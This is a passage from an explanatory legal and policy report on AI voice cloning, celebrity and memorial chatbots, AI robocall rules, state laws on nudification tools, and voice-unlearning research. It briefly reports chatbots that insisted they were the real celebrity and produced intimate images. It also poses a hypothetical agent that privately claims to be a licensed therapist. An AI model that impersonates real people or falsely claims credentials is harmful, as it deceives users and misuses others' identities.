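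Agents that copy only somebody's manner are harder to challenge. The old California cases protected performers whom the advertisers had not named, but audiences recognised those performers from a game-show robot or, for Bette Midler and Tom Waits, from a sound-alike singer. The law firm Phelps Dunbar puts the awards at $400,000 for Midler and $2.5 million for Waits. An agent that argued like a newspaper columnist under an invented name would seldom be recognisable from its prose, and the columnist would not own the opinions it copied.

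### Chatbots of celebrities and of the dead

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms had hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Users had made many of the chatbots, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some insisted they were the real person, and some produced realistic intimate pictures on request. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the article appeared.

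Replica laws treat the parts of such a chatbot separately. Its pictures are probably digital replicas, but its typed conversation is not, even if it makes up most of the exchange. The older right of publicity can cover the whole product. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), the rock band No Doubt had licensed lifelike avatars for a video game, but players could make the avatars perform songs the band had never agreed to. A California appeals court let the band's claim proceed despite the First Amendment, because the avatars were literal copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A celebrity chatbot also does what users ask under the celebrity's name, but much of its conversation may have little to do with what made the celebrity famous.

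In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. It was on Character.AI, a service where users build characters to talk to, and the company removed it after he complained. The NO FAKES bill would not have helped him, because the photograph was real and the rest was text. Washington's law protects names and photographs wherever the person lived, but if the person's identity had no commercial value, protection lasts only ten years after death, so Jennifer's would have ended in 2016.

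The newer California and New York laws on dead performers don't fit conversation either, because a chatbot that types answers to fans as a dead singer is not a film, a recording or a live musical performance. The singer's heirs could instead argue that the chatbot is merchandise, which both states already covered. When a family builds a chatbot from a relative's old messages, consent is seldom an obstacle, because the people who inherited the rights usually want the chatbot.

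### Rules that protect the listener

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a federal law from 1991, forbids most calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial". Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), a law firm update, quotes the ruling as covering "current AI technologies that generate human voices", including voice cloning. Several commenters had asked about the rule's scope, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, and the FCC refused to exempt software that does the work of a live human agent.

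A person who receives an unlawful call can recover $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The caller needs consent from the person who answers, whether the voice is a clone of a famous actor or belongs to nobody. The rule covers calls that a company makes, so it does not apply when a customer calls an insurer and an AI answers.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal trial courts may interpret the TCPA for themselves and need not accept the FCC's reading. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that AI calls still need consent, and it's hard to see how a court could decide that a cloned voice is not artificial. The FCC's rules on the form of consent are less secure. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that spoken consent is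 enough for telemarketing calls, although the FCC requires it in writing (Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*).

The FCC has also made it easier for companies to limit how people opt out. Under rules in effect since 25 November 2026, a company that makes informational calls, such as calls with news of a claim, can choose a single method for withdrawing consent if it discloses the method clearly. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) that the company may then ignore requests made in other ways. An insurer could therefore direct people to a website, and its agent could keep calling a customer who had plainly told it to stop.

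The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC for a wider exemption that would let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. It argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology predicted that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

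In 2024, calls in President Biden's cloned voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The FCC fined the consultant behind them $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for copying Biden's voice.

#### Impersonation and companion chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits impersonating a government body or a business. It would cover a scammer whose agent claims to be calling from a bank, but it does not cover impersonating an individual. In February 2024, the Commission proposed extending the rule to individuals and making companies liable for supplying the means of impersonation when they know or have reason to know of the misuse. Both were still proposals in 2025.

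State laws on companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user, mainly require disclosure and a plan for users who mention suicide. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exclude customer-service bots. A celebrity chatbot could comply with either law by announcing that it is an AI, even without the celebrity's permission.

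Under Tennessee's SB 1580, in effect since 1 July 2026, a person who develops or deploys an AI system may not "advertise or represent to the public" that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Individuals can sue under the law (LexBlog, 2026), and law firm Orrick's tracker lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

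Suppose an app offers counselling in the cloned voice of a well-known psychologist and advertises the agent as a therapist. Its users could sue under SB 1580, and the psychologist could sue under the ELVIS Act. If the advertising made no such claim but the agent told one user in a private session that it was a licensed therapist, a court would have to decide whether that was a representation "to the public". A person whose voice a company copies for private calls faces the same difficulty.

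### The voice actor and the insurer's agent

Suppose the insurer's agent calls customers' mobile phones, sometimes to discuss claims and sometimes to sell policies. The actor lives in New York, and the insurer chose the voice from a menu that listed it under an invented name. Neither the actor nor a customer could sue the agent itself. Tennessee has settled this point with an April 2026 law, listed by Orrick, that excludes AI from the definition of a person. The possible claims against the insurer are as follows.

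| Who sues | Law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Federal rules on automated calls | $500 or more per call if the customer had not consented |
| Customer | Companion-chatbot laws | No claim, because they exclude customer service |
| Actor | New York civil rights law | The strongest claim, if listeners recognise the voice and the calls have a link to New York |
| Actor | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | A claim over sales calls once the insurer knows, with claims calls in doubt |
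| Actor | Illinois's commercial rule | Arguable for sales calls if they count as "public use" of the voice, even if the insurer did not know |
| Actor | Washington's personality rights law | Arguable for sales calls, but weaker if the agent announces that it is an AI |
| Actor | California's section 3344, from 2027 | A claim over sales calls once the insurer knows |
| Actor | NO FAKES, if Congress passes it | Depends on whether the calls are public, and no liability if the insurer changes the voice promptly on learning the truth |

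New York's law fits best because it requires only a use for advertising or "the purposes of trade", not publication, a recording or a sales pitch. Ordinary damages do not depend on the insurer's knowledge, though a court can add exemplary damages for knowing use. An insurance company handles claims as part of the service it sells, which counters the objection the insurer might raise that answering a question about a claim is not trade. *Lehrman v. Lovo* shows that courts will apply the law to generated speech.

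Proof is a bigger problem. The actor might learn of the calls only if a friend received one. New York allows one party to record a call without telling the other, so the friend could supply a recording. Otherwise the actor would have to sue before asking the court to order the insurer to hand over any recordings it kept. New York's one-year limit could also bar the claim, though Oetken's reasoning about newly generated clips would help if the agent was still making calls.

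The actor may do better to sue the company that sold the voice, as Lehrman and Sage did. That company knows whose recordings it used, plays samples on its website and can withdraw the voice from all its customers at once. To continue as before, the insurer would still need two separate permissions: the actor's consent to the use of the voice and its own customers' agreement to receive automated calls.

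## Can a law require a model not to imitate someone?

A law can require the companies that run AI generators to refuse to make certain copies, and Utah will do this for sexual images from 1 January 2027. None of the replica laws covered so far requires this for voices. Experiments suggest that developers could make a speech model much worse at copying a chosen person without making it much worse at other voices. Recognising whose voice a customer has uploaded is harder, because software often confuses one speaker with another.

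Most replica laws are output rules, which punish people for publishing a copy. Data rules, such as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, control what a developer may train on. A refusal rule requires the generator not to supply a copy when a user asks for one. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools works partly this way, since providers need adequate safeguards.

### Utah's rule for sexual images

Utah's HB 276, *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), forbids a "generation service" to distribute a counterfeit intimate image without first getting the consent of the person depicted. The definition of such an image, taken from the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers AI-made intimate pictures of identifiable people that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The House passed the bill by 66 votes to 0 and the Senate by 23 to 3. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, according to the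 bill tracker of the advocacy group Better Utah.

In HB 276, "distribute" includes generating the image and then providing it to the user, so in practice the bill requires a service to refuse the request. A service that sent a replica to one customer could argue under the NO FAKES bill that it had not made the replica public, but under HB 276 sending the image to that customer is the violation, even if nobody else sees it.

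The person depicted must consent expressly, to the particular image, before the service generates it, and can revoke the consent at any time. The service has to run a consent system that:

- requires that person to give consent affirmatively;
- checks the person's identity "with reasonable accuracy";
- keeps a record of the consent for at least seven years.

A customer who ticks a box to say that a classmate has agreed would not satisfy these requirements, because the consent has to come from the classmate.

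Victims can sue without proving any loss. They can recover legal fees and actual damages, including for emotional distress. They can also recover punitive damages if the service acted willfully, recklessly or maliciously. A court that finds a violation must order the service to stop and to destroy the unlawful images it controls. Each distribution is a separate violation, and victims have at least ten years to sue.

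The ban applies regardless of what the service knew, but a safe harbor protects careful services whose safeguards sometimes fail. To qualify, a service must not present itself as a maker of such images. It must also publish and follow a written policy with reasonable safeguards, run the consent system and act promptly on complaints. A service that blocks all intimate images does not need a consent system. Most general image services will probably do this, since it is much cheaper than checking the identity of everyone in their customers' pictures.

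A victim's complaint must give specific facts showing that the service does not qualify for the safe harbor. If the court dismisses it and the amended version also falls short, the victim loses the case and pays the service's legal fees for the second motion to dismiss. One of the facts on the statute's list is that the service distributed an image of the plaintiff without requesting or obtaining consent. Victims know whether anyone asked them, so the rule is less severe than it looks, even though they cannot see how a company's safeguards work.

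HB 276 covers only services that process requests on computers they control, so it does not apply to a model that runs entirely on the user's own machine. Its ban also does not cover voices, and a similar rule for voices could not simply copy its consent requirement. In the voice actor's case, the insurer's telephone agent composes new sentences on every call, so the actor could not approve each one beforehand. A voice law would need to accept consent to a described use, as the state laws on replica contracts do.

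### Minnesota's stricter rule

Minnesota passed a harsher law, which took effect on 1 August 2026. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not let a user "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate part that the original did not show. The law has no exception for consent, no safe harbor and no requirement that the owner know about the misuse. It exempts tools that require technical skill from the user, which should protect ordinary photo-editing software. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Unlike Utah's law, it may also apply to software that runs on the user's own computer, because it covers downloads.

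xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July. As TechSpot reported, xAI called the law an overbroad restriction on speech that could cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. It also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. That is correct at the maximum penalty. The objection about shirtless men has some basis too, because Minnesota takes its definition of an intimate part from its criminal code, which lists the breast without distinguishing men from women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* replied that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" behind these images.

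The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused a last-minute request to block Minnesota's AI nudification law, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused again because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, but he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On 2 October, a federal appeals court halted the law while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts normally grant such a pause only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, so the law may not survive in its present form.

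The Minnesota law's main weakness may be that it has no knowledge requirement. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects the appeal to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. Utah has a better answer because, under its safe harbor, a service that has reasonable safeguards and responds to complaints is not liable for every failure.

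The Minnesota law changed a product before the appeals court halted it. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI altered Grok in the state after the law took effect. A law that punished only the users who shared the images would have given xAI much less reason to do so.

### Why deleting recordings does not prevent cloning

Someone who doesn't want a model to copy them might ask the developer to delete their data. "Machine unlearning" techniques try to undo part of what a model has learned. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use the term for two goals, removal and suppression. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model. Suppression makes a model or service less likely to produce particular content.

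Removing data from a model and preventing the model from generating that data are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. If a developer removes a phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the model might still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If the developer instead adds a filter that blocks the number, the model's parameters may still reflect it. In that case, the filter wouldn't satisfy a law that requires deletion, even if no user ever sees the number.

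Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on voices in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They trained VoiceBox, a zero-shot speech model, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. They then chose ten of those people at random and asked the model to copy each from a three-second clip. Software scored how similar the copies were to the speaker. On the same scale, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09.

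The original model's copies of the ten people scored 0.708. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch without any recordings of the ten, the most thorough deletion possible, and its copies scored 0.687, only 3% lower. The voice actor could therefore win the right to withdraw every recording from the training set and still be almost as easy to clone, because the model learned to copy voices from other people's recordings.

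### Training a model not to copy a voice

Kim and colleagues also developed a method of suppression, called teacher-guided unlearning:

1. The original model reads a text aloud without a reference clip, which produces a random voice.
2. The researchers pair that reading with a clip of a protected speaker.
3. They train the model further so that it responds to the protected speaker's clip with the random voice.
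4. They continue ordinary training on everyone else's recordings, so that the model can still copy other people.

They compared this with a simpler method, sample-guided unlearning, which uses recordings of other real speakers instead of the random voice. The table gives the similarity scores. The other speakers were people whose recordings the model had not trained on.

| Version of the model | Copies of the ten protected speakers | Copies of other speakers |
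|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Trained again without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

Teacher-guided unlearning made copies of the protected speakers sound like different people, while similarity for everyone else fell by less than 3%. Twenty-five listeners rated the similarity of the protected speakers' copies at 4.44 before the change and 1.28 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Unlearning had little effect on other people who sounded like a protected speaker, and scores for the recordings most like a protected speaker's fell from 0.637 to 0.622.

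The method also worked for someone who was not in the training data, lowering the score from 0.678 to 0.186. The main advantage of a refusal rule over a data rule is that it can protect such people. But they have to give the developer recordings of their voices to be protected.

A later test of teacher-guided unlearning, on the speech model F5-TTS, was less encouraging. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) report that similarity for the protected speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and that it also fell for other speakers, from 0.678 to 0.549. The extra training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. The two teams' scores are not strictly comparable, and Lee and colleagues were promoting their own method, though they used the earlier team's released code. It's unclear how well the first result would carry over to other commercial models.

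Their own method, TruS, needs no extra training. It averages the model's internal signals for 30 other speakers and compares the average with the signals for the protected speaker. The difference shows which part of the signal carries that person's identity, and the software subtracts most of that part while the model generates speech. For protected speakers outside the training data, the score fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and the rate of misread words rose from about 2% to 3%. The software leaves other speakers alone, so their copies did not change. A score of 0.488 is only partial protection, so developers could not rely on TruS to meet a law that required the result to be unrecognisable.

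Users can evade safeguards of every kind, most easily in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

### What a refusal rule for voices would need

To refuse to copy particular people's voices, a service needs a register of protected voices, a threshold for deciding that a clip matches one of them, and a way for customers to prove consent.

The register creates a privacy problem, because a service can only block a voice if it holds measurements of that voice. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for pictures of Spider-Man has to learn what Spider-Man looks like, so a developer who removes the character from the model may still need it elsewhere in the system. The Turkish system that Saygili and colleagues built calculates voice measurements in memory and never stores them, which protects privacy but means it could not keep a register. A service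 with a register would also have to measure every clip that customers upload, which could breach Illinois's biometric act.

The hardest part is setting the threshold for a match. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested voice matching against a register of about 1,100 Japanese voice actors. The test included recordings of 65 freelance actors who were not on the register, so any match with them was wrong. At a threshold where false matches and missed matches on real recordings were about equally common, a general system trained on English speech wrongly matched 49% of the freelancers' recordings to someone on the register, and a system trained on Japanese voice acting wrongly matched 17.5%. Synthetic voices designed without copying anyone matched a registered actor 17% of the time on the general system and 12% on the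 specialised one.

These rates are probably worse than a service would see with ordinary customers, because professional voice actors train their voices in similar ways and each performs in many styles. But performers are the people most likely to join a register. The general system also confused women's voices about four times as often as men's, but the specialised system didn't have this gap.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong matches but misses more genuine ones. When Kato tightened the general system's threshold, the share of one set of clones matched to the wrong actor fell from 19% to 0.3%, but the share matched to the right actor also fell, from 68% to 14%. The specialised system matched 57% to the right actor and none to the wrong one. Kato concluded that such systems can help to flag recordings for human review but should not trigger takedowns or penalties by themselves.

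#### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cloning service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are unauthorised attempts to copy someone on a register of 10,000 voices. The software compares each clip with every voice on the register, and its matching threshold catches 90% of these attempts. The chance that an unrelated clip matches a given voice is one in a million, so across 10,000 voices about 1% of unrelated clips match somebody.

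A stricter threshold might cut the chance of a false match to one in ten million but catch only 60% of unauthorised requests. The last row of the table shows the looser threshold with a larger register of 100,000 voices.

| Setting | Unauthorised requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, 10,000 voices | 900 of 1,000 | About 9,900 | 8% |
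| Stricter threshold, 10,000 voices | 600 of 1,000 | About 1,000 | 38% |
| Looser threshold, 100,000 voices | 900 of 1,000 | About 95,000 | 1% |

In every row, most blocks are wrong because unauthorised requests are rare, and the share of wrong blocks grows as more people join the register. At this level of accuracy, a register open to everyone would be nearly useless on its own, and Kato's tests suggest that real systems can be much less accurate.

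A wrong block matters less if the customer can clear it quickly. The service could ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, as Saygili and colleagues already do before fine-tuning, and compare the reading with one clip instead of 10,000 voices. The size of the register would then no longer matter, and most innocent customers would lose a minute. But this check would exclude some of the people who benefit most from cloning, such as a singer who has lost her voice and wants to recreate it from old recordings. They would need another route, perhaps a signed permission that staff review.

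A simpler law could drop the register and require live consent before any cloning. This would be close to Utah's rule for sexual images, under which the service must refuse unless the person depicted agrees. It would protect everybody, including people who had never heard of a register. But it would conflict with free speech in some cases, such as when a comedian wants to clone a senator's voice for a sketch and the senator hasn't consented.

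### Free speech and the courts

Courts have recently struck down several laws on political deepfakes. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled against two California laws. One restricted deceptive AI content about elections. Mendez wrote that it suffered from "a compendium of traditional First Amendment infirmities", according to the conservative blog Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025). According to the think tank AEI, the court recognised that AI content raised a new question but did not think this justified departing from established free-speech principles. The other law required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Mendez found that it violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

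In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law that made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media if it risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing people's votes. She ruled that the law "discriminates based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026). Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the decision an important victory for satire.

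Courts may still uphold some output rules. These rulings concerned political speech, which receives the strongest protection, and the laws protected elections rather than a person's control over their own identity. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a performer from suing a television station that had broadcast his entire act. A rule against using someone's cloned voice in advertisements should therefore be fairly safe. Tennessee's publication clause is more vulnerable to challenge, because it can cover a song that is released for free and criticises the singer it imitates.

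Rules on training data burden speech less directly, since they do not ban any particular message. A judge refused to suspend California's disclosure law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). But that law only requires a summary of the training data. Developers would have stronger objections to a law that required every speaker's consent, because it could prevent them from building a model at all.

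A broad refusal rule would probably burden speech the most. An output rule lets a comedian publish a sketch and defend it as satire in court, but a refusal rule can prevent the comedian from making it. Software that compares voices also cannot judge whether a request is for satire or fraud. Utah largely avoids this problem by covering only realistic intimate images of people who have not agreed to them. A rule extended to all voices would need exceptions for satire and news, and a service would have to decide whether one applied before the recording was made.

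### Proof, timing and payment

Under an output rule, the victim can play a recording in court but must still show whose voice it is, and Kato's findings suggest that a similarity score is weak evidence of that. A company could lawfully license one actor's voice and then face a claim from another actor whom the clone happens to resemble. Under a data rule, the company holds the evidence, which has been the main difficulty so far for the Illinois narrators.

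Refusal rules are easier to test from outside. Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice without permission on six services, and a regulator could run a similar test every month. A high success rate would be good evidence that the safeguards were unreasonable, though one successful attempt would not prove it.

Refusal rules also apply earlier than a right to sue. If a fraudster wants to clone a daughter's voice to call her mother, a service that requires live consent could stop the copy, whereas a lawsuit would come too late. A register would help only if the daughter had joined it.

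Only data rules would pay people simply for having helped to train a model. Output rules compensate a voice actor once someone publishes a recognisable copy of their voice. A rule requiring models to refuse unauthorised imitation could help the actor sell permission to a service that cannot lawfully clone the voice without it. The thousands of other speakers in the training set would still receive nothing, even though the model could not exist without their combined recordings.

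Individual narrators have little bargaining power. When Kim and colleagues trained their model without ten of the speakers, its copies of other people's voices barely changed, scoring 0.643 instead of 0.649. A developer could therefore leave out any one narrator rather than pay them. Narrators would probably need a union or a collective licence to get a good price.

### The cost to small developers

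Output rules cost small developers the least, because whoever publishes the copy is usually liable. A rule on training data could ruin them. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a start-up that trained on 7,000 identifiable speakers (the number in the experiment by Kim and colleagues) without express consent from any of them could owe at least $7 million. A large company could afford that or buy a licensed collection instead.

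The cost of a refusal rule depends on its design. A small firm would find it expensive to repeat 430 hours of training whenever someone asks for protection, but a method like TruS adds no training. A public body could also run one register for everybody. The penalties matter at least as much. Under Minnesota's law, a small service could owe $500,000 for a single image even if it had taken care, but under Utah's it could rely on the safe harbor.

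Utah's HB 276 ban covers only services that process requests on their own computers, which also helps individual developers. Someone who releases an image model for people to run at home has no duties under the ban, but a hobbyist who puts the same model on a website does. The hobbyist's cheapest option is to block intimate images altogether. A voice-cloning service could not block copies of real people's voices, because they are its whole product, so even a small one would have to build or buy a reliable way to check consent.
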